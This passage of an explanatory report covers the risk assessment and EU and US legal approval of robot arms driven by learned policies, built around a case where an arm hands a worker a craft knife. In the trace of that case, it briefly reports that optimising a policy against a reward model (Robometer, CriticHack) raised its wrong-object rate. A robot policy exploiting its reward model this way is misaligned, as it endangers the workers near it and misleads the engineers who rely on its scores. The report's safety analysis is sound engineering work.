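An integrator can use the list to remember when people will be near the robot, but can't use it to work out what the arm might do at those times, which is the other half of the analysis.

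If a written program has one movement for each of six drawers, the assessor has six movements to check. With a learned policy, there might be ten objects in each drawer, four ways to grip each object and three places to hand it over, which makes 720 combinations. A tool left on the bench would add more.

The bigger difficulty is estimating the probability of each combination, which the assessor needs in order to estimate risk. These probabilities change with the wording of the request, the surroundings and each round of training. If a programmed arm never visits the knife drawer, the probability for that drawer is practically zero. For a learned policy, the probability has to come from tests, which apply only to the version and conditions tested.

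### Tracing the wrong-drawer case

In the wrong-drawer case, the arm offers the worker an open craft knife, blade first, instead of the housing. Suppose the integrator has allowed contact at up to 0.15 m/s near the worker's hands.

| Limit | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The arm approaches at 0.15 m/s | The blade can still cut at that speed |
| Separation | Where contact isn't allowed, the arm stops before the worker reaches it | The worker can reach for the stationary blade |
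| Force | The arm stays below 140 N | The limit is for blunt contact, and a blade cuts with far less force |
| Position | The arm stays inside its permitted space | The knife drawer is inside that space |
| Reliability | Every safety function works at PL d | None of them identifies the object |

The worker can supply all the energy for the injury while the robot is stationary. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 m/s has 0.77 J of kinetic energy, about twice what SARA shield allows for a free hand and a pointed corner, and a craft knife is much sharper than that corner.

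Illustrative figures show how the risk estimate depends on the policy. At one delivery a minute over two eight-hour shifts, the arm makes 960 deliveries a day, or 240,000 in a 250-day year. Suppose that:

- it opens a wrong drawer in one delivery out of 1,000, or 240 times a year
- one in five of those is the knife drawer, which makes 48
- it takes out an open blade in a quarter of those cases, which makes 12
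- the worker fails to notice the blade in one case out of ten

That is 1.2 cuts a year, and a cut to a tendon could be permanent. If retraining tripled the rate of wrong drawers, as optimising against Robometer roughly did on the Franka arm, the estimate would rise to 3.6 cuts a year with no change to the drawers, the worker or the safety functions.

### Choosing the measures

Removing the knife stops the sequence of events that leads to harm, however often the policy chooses the wrong drawer. It is a much better safeguard than a policy update that halves the error rate, because the next update could double that rate again.

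| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep knives out of the drawers | The arm can't normally find one | Somebody may put one back |
| Stock only a restricted set of blunt parts | Most wrong deliveries become a nuisance | Every new part needs a check |
| Unlock only the requested drawer | The policy can't open the others | A knife may be in the right drawer |
| Fit a guard around the gripper | It covers short blades and points | Long objects stick out |
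| Deliver parts to a tray | The worker can look before touching | The worker may reach without looking |
| Require confirmation before handover | The worker can reject a wrong object | The worker may approve without looking |

The drawer locks work best with a menu of part names. Ordinary software can then look up which drawer holds the selected part and release that lock, without using the policy's interpretation of the request. Free-form speech would be more convenient, but a recognition error could unlock the wrong drawer. If the integrator relies on the lock to prevent injury, the lock becomes part of a safety function and needs a suitable performance level.

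Locks also create a new hazard. The arm may now pull on a locked drawer 240 times a year, which could tip over a light cabinet, so the integrator should bolt the cabinet down. Repeating the assessment is meant to catch problems like this.

The arm could stop outside the worker's reach, show a picture of the object and wait for the worker to press a button. This confirmation step is weaker than it looks, because at the error rate above the worker would approve about 999 correct deliveries for every wrong one, and would quite possibly stop looking at the picture. Both the confirmation step and a warning sign should be used only in addition to removing the knife.

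### Heat, chemicals and falling objects

A protective stop can itself cause a spill. If the arm carries a mug at 1 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², the surface of the liquid tilts by about 14°. In a mug 8 cm across, the liquid rises about 1 cm at the edge, and the first slosh can be twice as high. The arm might therefore keep a safe distance from the worker and still throw hot coffee over their hand. A lid or gentler braking helps, but gentler braking requires more distance from the worker.

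Even without an impact, a metal part that has just left an oven can burn someone who takes it from a stationary gripper. Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO 10218-2:2025 now refers to the ISO 13732 series on hot and cold surfaces. An integrator can use the limits in that series for a known workpiece, but a camera may not show that a steel part is hot. A temperature sensor at the pick-up point would detect the heat more reliably than the policy.

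Chemicals can harm people well outside the protective field. A gripper might crush a plastic bottle of solvent, or the policy might make the arm pour an acidic cleaner into bleach, which would release chlorine gas and keep reacting after the arm stopped. Since ISO 10218-2 excludes inherently dangerous loads, the integrator should keep them out of the arm's reach or find another basis for assessing them.

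A dropped load can also travel further than the arm. An object released 1 m above the floor at a horizontal speed of 1 m/s lands about 0.45 m away, and a round one may keep rolling. The separation formula accounts for the robot's stopping distance but not for how far a dropped load travels. The gripper's ability to hold the load therefore needs a separate check, and a successful test with a dry cardboard box is weak evidence that the gripper can hold an oily steel cylinder.

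A robot arm can cause harm long after it has moved away. It may leave a drawer open at shin height or put a knife under a cloth on the bench. An assessment that covers only the time when the arm and worker are together would miss both hazards.

### Three ways to analyse the failure

Under ISO 12100, the assessor chooses how to find hazards. One method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts with the parts of a system. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it could fail, the effects of each failure, and how someone would notice it. FMEA suits the drawer locks, where an analyst can consider a broken spring, a stuck bolt or a switch that reports the wrong position. Hartmann and colleagues report that the robot manufacturer's part of the new standard lists FMEA among its verification methods.

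Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works less well for the learned policy. An analyst can add the line "policy selects wrong object", but no component has broken, so replacing or duplicating a part doesn't help. Two copies of the same network would select the same wrong object. FMEA also covers only the failures that the analyst thinks of.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, then examines each control action for ways it could be unsafe. For the action "offer the object to the worker", the four standard categories give:

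- Not provided: the arm holds the housing back, so the worker leans into the cell to get it.
- Provided when unsafe: the arm offers the knife.
- Wrong timing or order: the arm offers a part while the worker is looking away.
- Wrong duration: the arm lets go before the worker has a firm grip, or keeps hold while the worker pulls.

The analyst then looks for causes. The policy may not distinguish between the drawers, the camera may not show the blade, or the worker may expect every delivery to be a housing. The diagram can include the developer and the reward model, so the analyst can trace the choice of the wrong drawer back to the training scores. The analysis can also produce a requirement that the arm must not offer an object until something other than the policy has identified it.

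STPA doesn't give a probability, so it can't complete the risk estimate. It also needs a list of control actions, and a policy that directly outputs joint movements has no separate command such as "offer the object". The analyst has to invent categories like this one, and the policy could do something that fits none of them.

ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses harm from foreseeable misuse and from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. It is a standard for road vehicles, so a robot integrator can borrow its method but can't use it to show that a robot conforms. The analyst looks for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that expose them. In the drawer case, the insufficiency is that the policy doesn't reliably connect a name with a drawer. A neighbouring drawer that is already partly open could be a triggering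 condition.

The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers reduce known hazards by changing or restricting the system, and test for unknown ones. Testing finds hazards slowly if their triggers are rare. If a dangerous arrangement occurs once in 10,000 deliveries, there is a 61% chance that it won't occur in 5,000 representative test deliveries, yet it would occur in the example cell about every ten days.

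SOTIF fits the wrong-drawer case best because it treats the failure as a limitation of a working system and leads to tests that could find it. STPA is better for deciding where to put a barrier. An integrator could sensibly use STPA first for this cell, then SOTIF-style testing, and keep FMEA for the locks, gripper and sensors.

### Bounding the task and testing its edges

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Developers of automated vehicles use it to specify conditions such as road type and weather. For a learned robot task, it can replace part of the missing task description if something outside the policy checks that the conditions hold.

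| Condition | Permitted range | Enforcement | Test at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 12 listed parts, none sharp or hot | Stock control and drawer locks | Two similar parts side by side |
| Drawers | All closed before a request | A switch on each drawer | A drawer open by slightly less than the switch can detect |
| Requests | Part names on a menu | Menu software | Parts with similar names |
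| Lighting | 300 to 1,000 lux | Light sensor | Both limits, with glare |
| People | One worker at the bench | Scanner | The worker leaning towards the drawers |
| Policy | One recorded set of weights | Fingerprint check at start-up | Full repeat after an update |

Testing one condition at a time can miss hazards that arise only when conditions combine. In the CriticHack stacking task, a decoy of nearly the right colour caused trouble only in the favoured position, so testing colour alone, with the decoy in the other position, would have made the policy look safe.

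The first five conditions, with three settings each, give 243 combinations. A well-chosen set of 18 combinations includes every pair of settings. If the integrator runs 300 deliveries in each of the 18, the total is 5,400 deliveries, or 90 hours at one a minute. If a combination produces no wrong deliveries in 300 attempts, the test rules out an error rate above about 1% for that combination, at 95% confidence.

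An error rate of 1% would still mean almost ten wrong deliveries a day. These tests can therefore show that a policy is useful or expose a bad one, but they can't justify leaving a knife in the drawer.

Approval can also be limited to a particular use. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the Norwegian company Wybe Labs, would authorise one robot for one class of task at one site. The same arm would need separate authorisation for a warehouse and a care home, and experience in the warehouse wouldn't count towards the care home. A robot outside its authorised task would first secure any object it was holding, which is sensible if the object is dangerous, such as a knife. It would then announce its status, withdraw, call the responsible person and wait.

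Eide and Holt give an example threshold for more independent work in an institution of at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. A robot could pass with one intervention in 400 hours, but a robot whose true rate was three times the limit would also pass about 20% of the time. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as proposals that need evidence, and a longer trial would be an obvious improvement.

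### Semantic-safety tests

Developers of robot models have their own tests for hazards like the knife. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) distinguishes physical action safety, such as avoiding obstacles and limiting contact force, from semantic action safety, which depends on what objects and actions mean. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes semantic safety as a long tail of common-sense constraints. Developers want a model that has already learned these constraints because nobody could write them all down.

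The best-known test is Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced it together with "constitutions", written rules that a model reads before deciding what to do. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, expanded it into ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on US hospital injury reports, with questions about the likely injury and the effect of an action
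- 287 generated videos in which a situation becomes dangerous, with questions about the risk and the last moment to intervene
- 164 images paired with a rule about the robot, such as a weight limit, where the model must point only to objects the rule permits

In September 2025, the leading models identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. In the image test, models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, so they were much better at recognizing danger in general than at following the limits of a particular robot. Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on just 200 further examples with written reasoning, and it broke the rules less often than any of the major models.

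Scores have since improved a great deal. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the figures that Google DeepMind published in July 2026 with its model Gemini Robotics ER 2:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

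The bottom row shows why these tables need careful reading. When Google DeepMind released ER 1.6 in April, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) called it the company's safest robotics model yet and reported a substantial improvement in following rules such as "don't handle liquids". The paper's chart gave separate scores for written answers, points and boxes, so the April and July results may not be comparable. Either way, a buyer could learn very little from "safest yet" about how often the model would break a rule.

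Newer tests are closer to what robots do. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores for this test. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examines the recorded movements of policies in existing robot benchmarks and counts tasks that a robot completed unsafely. This is valuable because an ordinary success rate would count a task as successful even if the arm swept a glass off the bench while delivering the right part.

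*LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark for robots run by general-purpose AI models, and a safety layer with three gates. The planner and all the gates use the same safety rules. This keeps their decisions consistent, but a hazard missing from the rules could pass through every gate.

### What a score leaves out

In the wrong-drawer case, the worker could receive the knife even if the planning model got a perfect score. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that plans the steps and leaves the movements to a separate policy. The planner would correctly judge that fetching a plastic housing is safe, and the policy would then open the wrong drawer. A planner that watched the cameras might notice in time, but confirming this would require a test of the complete cell.

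Eide and Holt similarly point out that ASIMOV doesn't capture sensor errors, imprecise movement or problems that build up over a long shift. But they read too much into its violation rates of over 30% when they cite them as evidence that models would fail to refuse a care-home resident's request for insulin. Those rates came from models pointing at objects in images, and the July scores are much better.

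An assessor also can't convert a benchmark score into a risk without knowing how often the hazard arises. The images in ASIMOV-2.0 are designed to include an object that breaks the rule. A model that fails on 2% of such images might cause almost no harm in a cell with only blunt parts, but could fail daily in a workshop full of blades. The score also counts a mislabelled box and an exposed knife equally if each is one test item, whereas ISO 12100 requires the assessor to consider severity.

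Jindal and colleagues hope that better scores will help AI systems meet standards based on performance levels and safety integrity levels. But those levels depend on timing and hardware as well as correct answers. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume only once the area was clear. But according to Utomo, the model's streaming service accepts only one image a second, and a person can walk 1.6 m between images, so even perfect recognition within 1 m could come too late.

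The tests are still worth running because a poor score is a good reason to reject a model, and the individual mistakes can suggest hazards for the integrator's own analysis. A model that refuses to pick up a knife also reduces how often the other safeguards are needed. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

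Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. An integrator who left the knife in the drawer because the model scored 97.9% would be relying on it for a prohibited use.

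## Legal approval and changes after approval

After the risk assessment, the integrator has to show that the cell may legally go into service. From 20 January 2027, the main European law on this is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. It sets health and safety requirements for machines and determines when an independent body has to check them. That check is usually unnecessary for a learned policy if conventional safety functions surround it. The legal consequences of retraining the policy are less clear.

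### Who declares the cell safe

The Machinery Regulation puts most of the duties on the manufacturer. In the example cell, the manufacturer is the integrator, even though another company built the arm. The arm's maker supplies it as partly completed machinery, with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The integrator assesses the finished cell, compiles the technical documentation, signs the EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. A factory that builds a cell for its own use has the same duties.

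A general-purpose robot does not fit this scheme well, because the law defines machinery as parts joined for a specific application. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) explains in its preamble that "specific application" means the well-defined operations for which the product is designed. A robot sold to do whatever its owner asks has no such operations, so its maker may have to name some before declaring the robot a finished machine.

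There are three routes to approval:

- **Unlisted machinery.** The manufacturer checks its own product.
- **Machinery in Annex I, Part B.** The manufacturer may check its own product only if it follows harmonised standards (or equivalent EU specifications) that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose.
- **Machinery in Annex I, Part A.** A notified body, meaning an independent assessor that a member state has designated, must take part.

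Industrial robots are on neither list. A scanner that detects people and a controller that runs safety functions are both in Part B, but if the integrator buys them as finished products, their makers will already have met its requirements. The integrator can therefore usually approve the example cell without involving anybody else.

### When a learned system needs a third party

Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machinery with such systems built in, but the notified body then assesses only those systems.

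The policy in the example cell chooses drawers and movements, while the scanner, speed monitor and brakes protect the worker. Because the policy doesn't ensure a safety function, the cell needs no third-party assessment under the wording of Part A, even if the policy keeps learning after installation.

Other learned systems are harder to classify. A network that can cancel the scanner's stops clearly performs a safety function. A network that can only add stops probably does too if the integrator relies on those stops in the risk assessment, because the risk would rise if the network failed. If the scanner is sufficient without those extra stops, the integrator can reasonably leave the network out of the safety case. A humanoid's balancing policy is harder to classify because the robot can't reach a safe standstill without it. A notified body might have to assess that policy, and nobody has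 yet established a failure rate for one.

The preamble justifies third-party assessment by the opacity, autonomy, connectivity and data dependence of self-evolving systems. A task policy can have all of these properties too. Yet a notified body might spend months assessing the network that stops the arm for a person without ever examining the task policy that has the arm pick up a knife.

The European Commission may add a category to the Part A list if it poses a serious potential risk and, for example, existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. Learned task policies could plausibly fit that description. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report from the construction equipment industry, notes that the Commission has finished collecting data for a study of machinery accidents that could support a revision.

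### What Annex III requires of learning machines

Annex III contains the health and safety requirements, and some of those relevant to a learned policy apply to every machine. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

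Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy have further requirements:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- The control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
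- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it inherently safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond appropriately to people and communicate what it is going to do and why.

Unlike Part A of Annex I, these requirements apply whether or not the learned system performs a safety function. A task policy that keeps learning may therefore have to stay within a defined task even if it doesn't need third-party assessment.

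An integrator can enforce the movement space with position limits, but the task is harder to enforce. If the integrator defines it as delivering the part selected on the menu, every delivery of a wrong object goes beyond the task. At the illustrative rate of one wrong drawer in 1,000 deliveries, that would be 240 breaches a year, and Annex III doesn't give a tolerable rate. The integrator could instead define the task as delivering any object in the drawers. Delivering the knife would then be within the task, but the risk assessment would have to justify it. It is better to define the task narrowly and enforce it with drawer locks and stock control.

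If the state of the art doesn't allow a machine to meet every objective in Annex III, the machine must come as close as possible. This allowance is little help with the knife, because the knife is easy to remove. It could matter more for a humanoid, because Annex III requires that machines be stable enough not to fall over and that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation. A walking robot can't meet the power-failure requirement by itself, but it might with a barrier that keeps people out of its falling range.

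The recording requirement covers only the decisions of safety systems, so after an accident the data might show that the arm stayed below 0.15 m/s but not why the policy opened the knife drawer. An integrator who wants to investigate such failures should also record the request, the camera images and the policy version.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that continue to learn in use, or it could also cover a network that developers have trained once and frozen.

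The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, since a frozen network's weights don't change. Annex III refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour, which suggests that both happen after the machine leaves the factory. The preamble also excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the third-party requirement.

In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the testing company Intertek (2025) favours the broad reading. It argues that a pre-trained model may be self-evolving if it behaves adaptively during operation, because the law concerns what a system can do and not only when it learns. Intertek sells compliance services, so it could gain from a wider requirement, but its reading has some support in the text. The preamble goes on to describe the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions",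 which poorly describes a vision network. A frozen network can also be as opaque and dependent on its training data as one that is still learning.

Intertek points out that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters, so the narrow reading would exempt most learned safety systems. That seems hard to reconcile with the reasons for requiring a third party, and the broad reading seems better for safety. But the narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, because lawmakers who wanted to include every trained network could have left out "self-evolving" and just referred to machine learning.

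| Learned system | Third-party assessment | Limit to a defined task |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen task policy | No | Only on the broad reading |
| Task policy that keeps learning | No | Yes |
| Frozen network that can cancel stops | Only on the broad reading | Only on the broad reading |
| Network that can cancel stops and keeps learning | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that the task policies have no safety function and that every machine operates with varying levels of autonomy. For a frozen task policy, the disagreement affects the legal limit on its task but not the need for a notified body. Even on the narrow reading, the integrator has to eliminate the knife's hazards or reduce their risks, because that general duty applies to all machinery.

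Official guidance hasn't settled the question. IBF Solutions, which sells safety assessment software, reports that industry representatives consider the meaning unclear and expect this to complicate their choice of software design. The Commission is writing a guide to the new law. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering seats, vibration, overhead power lines and protection against software corruption. The chapter on software corruption includes parts of the section on control systems, but not the requirements for self-evolving machines.

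In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The complete guide is officially due by the end of 2026, only weeks before the law applies, and it won't be legally binding. An integrator who wants to use a frozen network for a safety function should therefore consult a notified body early, or avoid the question by using a conventional scanner to protect people.

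### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will no longer apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change and obliges the Commission to add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation instead. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later.

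The Commission will set the new requirements through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, which can be extended by two more, so the Commission should finish by about the start of April 2028 to allow for the full four months.

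In August 2026, the Commission had launched a proposal, but nobody yet knew exactly how each requirement would carry over, according to Ståhl and Romani's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). In the meantime, manufacturers of high-risk systems can use the relevant AI Act standards to show that their systems conform. This may not help much at first, because delays in preparing those standards were one of the reasons for the Omnibus. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised AI standards for machinery aren't available yet either, though the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full.

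Lawmakers received the machinery amendment at short notice and disagreed about it for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament eventually adopted the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Industry has generally welcomed the Omnibus because it should make compliance simpler, according to a summary published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

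Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, fear that workers will have weaker protection. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a person, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law leaves out. They also worry that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

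The objection about standards is a good one, and the Commission could write weaker requirements than the unions want. But the Machinery Regulation already offers more protection than Ståhl and Romani suggest. It requires protection against software corruption, and it would require the forklift to keep a record of its safety decisions if the braking system counted as self-evolving. Manufacturers have to keep this record for the authorities, so an injured worker might not get to see it. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in other regulated products until August 2028, so moving the rules to another law isn't the main cause of the delay.

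The future requirements may make no difference to the example cell. They will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, which for products generally depends on whether the product needs third-party assessment. A policy that hands over knives could count as a safety component, because the Omnibus definition includes components whose failure endangers people. But if the cell doesn't need third-party assessment, its policy probably won't be high-risk, and the integrator would assess the cell in much the same way after 2028 as before.

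### When an update becomes a substantial modification

A change to a machine in service can require a new approval if it is a "substantial modification". The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines this as a physical or digital change that meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
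4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The fourth condition has odd consequences for learned policies, because whether an update meets the definition depends on the remedy as well as the danger. The table applies the definition to three updates to the example cell, assuming the manufacturer foresaw none of them.

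| Update | Effect on safety | Remedy | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reward | Wrong-drawer deliveries triple | Remove the knives | Probably not |
| Retrained reward | Wrong-drawer deliveries triple | Add drawer locks linked to the safety controller | Probably |
| New object set | Pointed tools could injure the worker | Sheathe the points | Probably not |
| New object set | Heavy parts could tip over the arm's stand | Bolt the stand to the floor | Probably |
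| Higher speed limit | The arm needs more distance to stop | Enlarge the scanner's existing field | Arguable |
| Higher speed limit | The arm needs more distance to stop | Connect a second scanner | Probably |

With the retrained reward, the illustrative estimate rises from 1.2 to 3.6 cuts a year. If emptying one drawer is enough to solve the problem, the update doesn't meet the fourth condition, even though most people would call the increase substantial. The owner presumably can't avoid the definition by choosing an inadequate remedy, because the test depends on what the change requires. If two remedies are adequate, the owner has a legal incentive to choose the simpler one, which in this case is also safer.

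A new object set may not count as a modification. ISO 10218-2 treats the workpieces as part of the robot application, but the Machinery Regulation's definition of machinery doesn't mention them. Putting a different part in a drawer could therefore count as a change in how the owner uses the machine. If the instructions list 12 permitted parts and the owner adds a chisel, the owner is using the cell outside its intended use, and the integrator should have considered whether that was foreseeable.

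The speed limit is easier to analyse because its effect is measurable. With the example cell's braking and an allowance of 0.25 m, raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 m/s increases the required separation from 1.48 to 2.13 m. If the existing scanner can cover the larger area, the change requires new safety settings but no added device. A literal reading would exclude such a change, even though a mistake in those settings could seriously injure somebody. An integrator should repeat the validation whatever the legal label.

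### Who is responsible after an update

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. They must carry out a new conformity assessment and declare on their sole responsibility that the machine conforms. If the cell is part of a larger production line and the change affects only the arm, the duties cover only the arm. Consumers who modify their own machines are exempt.

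If the factory's engineers connect a second scanner so the arm can run faster, the factory becomes the manufacturer. If a developer installs new weights remotely and the change is substantial, the developer should be responsible. It is less clear who carries out the modification when the developer sends an update and a factory employee presses "install". The contract should cover this, although it can't override the law.

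The rule is stricter for importers and distributors. They become manufacturers if they modify a product already on the market in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change isn't substantial. A distributor could easily meet this condition by fine-tuning a robot's policy before delivery.

When a change isn't substantial, the original manufacturer remains the manufacturer. The integrator's declaration still describes the cell as it was approved, and the factory has a separate duty as an employer to keep its equipment safe. A harmful policy update could then be missed, because the developer may regard it as routine maintenance, the integrator may not know about it, and the factory may assume that somebody else tested it.

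Responsibility is simpler to assign when a policy learns on the robot. The manufacturer designed the policy to change, so the changes are presumably foreseen and remain the manufacturer's responsibility. The risk assessment must then cover the behaviour the policy could learn, which is much harder than assessing a fixed set of weights.

### Planning for policy updates

A foreseen update isn't a substantial modification. According to the preamble, the risk assessment should address foreseen software updates, so it is reasonable to treat an update as foreseen only if the manufacturer has assessed the risks it could bring. Writing "the policy will receive updates" shouldn't be enough for a manufacturer to consider every future version approved.

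For the example cell, a useful update plan would specify:

- which files may change, and who may change them
- the objects and drawers that every version must be limited to
- the safety settings that must stay the same
- the tests a new version must pass, including a maximum rate of wrong-object failures
- how the factory can return to the previous version

An update that stays within the plan would need testing but not a new approval. If the developer wanted to add sharp tools, change the safety settings or let the policy learn on the factory floor, the integrator would have to reopen the risk assessment.

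The 5,400 test deliveries described earlier take 90 hours, but a cell that runs two eight-hour shifts five days a week has only 80 hours of production time. A developer who wanted to release a new version every week would therefore need a second cell for testing, or a simulator whose results reliably matched those from the real cell. Monthly releases are probably more realistic for most companies.

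The fingerprint check at start-up can then block any version that hasn't passed the tests.

### The United States

The United States has no equivalent step for approving industrial robots before they go on sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. It has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on machine guarding and on isolating energy during maintenance apply to them.

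Employers also have a general duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. To enforce this duty, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

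OSHA could make a reasonable case about the knife drawer. A blade can cut a tendon, and emptying the drawer is feasible. Showing that the hazard was recognized might be difficult, because few employers read research on reward models. But if the integrator's risk assessment mentioned wrong-object failures and the employer had a copy, the employer would have a hard time claiming ignorance.

The chapter on industrial robot systems in OSHA's Technical Manual describes their hazards and explains risk assessment and safeguarding. It is guidance and creates no new legal duties. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, is more detailed. This standard is voluntary, but a buyer can require it in a contract, and OSHA can cite it as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. Because it follows the ISO text, American integrators have the same difficulty as European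 ones in describing the task of a learned policy.

For policy updates, the American approach has the advantage that an employer's duty is continuous and doesn't depend on whether a change counts as substantial. If retraining triples the number of wrong-drawer deliveries, the employer has to deal with the hazard, though emptying a drawer may be enough. The disadvantage is that nobody has to sign a new declaration, so officials may not examine the update until after an injury. The developer who sent the update usually isn't the injured worker's employer, and is more likely to face a product liability claim than an OSHA citation.

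## What incident records show and leave out

Injury records show where conventional robot safeguards have failed, and a robot with a learned policy relies on many of the same safeguards. But none of the main studies separates learned policies from ordinary task programs, so they can't show whether a learned reward makes a robot more dangerous.

### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

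For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Sanders, Şener and Chen's *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used the reports that employers must send to OSHA when an injury leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a stay in hospital.

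*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) includes less serious injuries, and 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) combines government statistics and accident investigation reports from South Korea.

| Data | Period | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
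|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths (Layne) | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Severe US accidents (Sanders and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Ohio claims (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |
| Korean accidents (Lee and colleagues) | 2009–2019 | 369 | not given | not given |

In 75 of the Ohio claims, the researchers couldn't tell whether the robot was fixed or mobile.

In the severe US accidents, fixed robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. Mobile robots account for 30% of those accidents but only 6% of the Ohio claims. The Ohio data start in 2001, when workplaces had far fewer mobile robots, so the difference may not mean that mobile robots cause worse injuries.

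None of these sources gives a usable figure for collaborative robots. Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the Ohio claims as "collaborative", but they apply the label to applications such as welding and material handling, whether or not the robot had force limits or was designed to work without a fence. Welders and similar workers were the largest occupational group. The 76% is therefore not evidence that collaborative robots cause most robot injuries.

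"Robot-related" also covers more than it suggests. About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting robot parts, and in 202 claims the robot had no power at the time. Investigators in Washington State include remote-controlled demolition machines in the category. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes one that pinned its operator against a wall after he bumped the remote control, so no policy or task program caused the movement.

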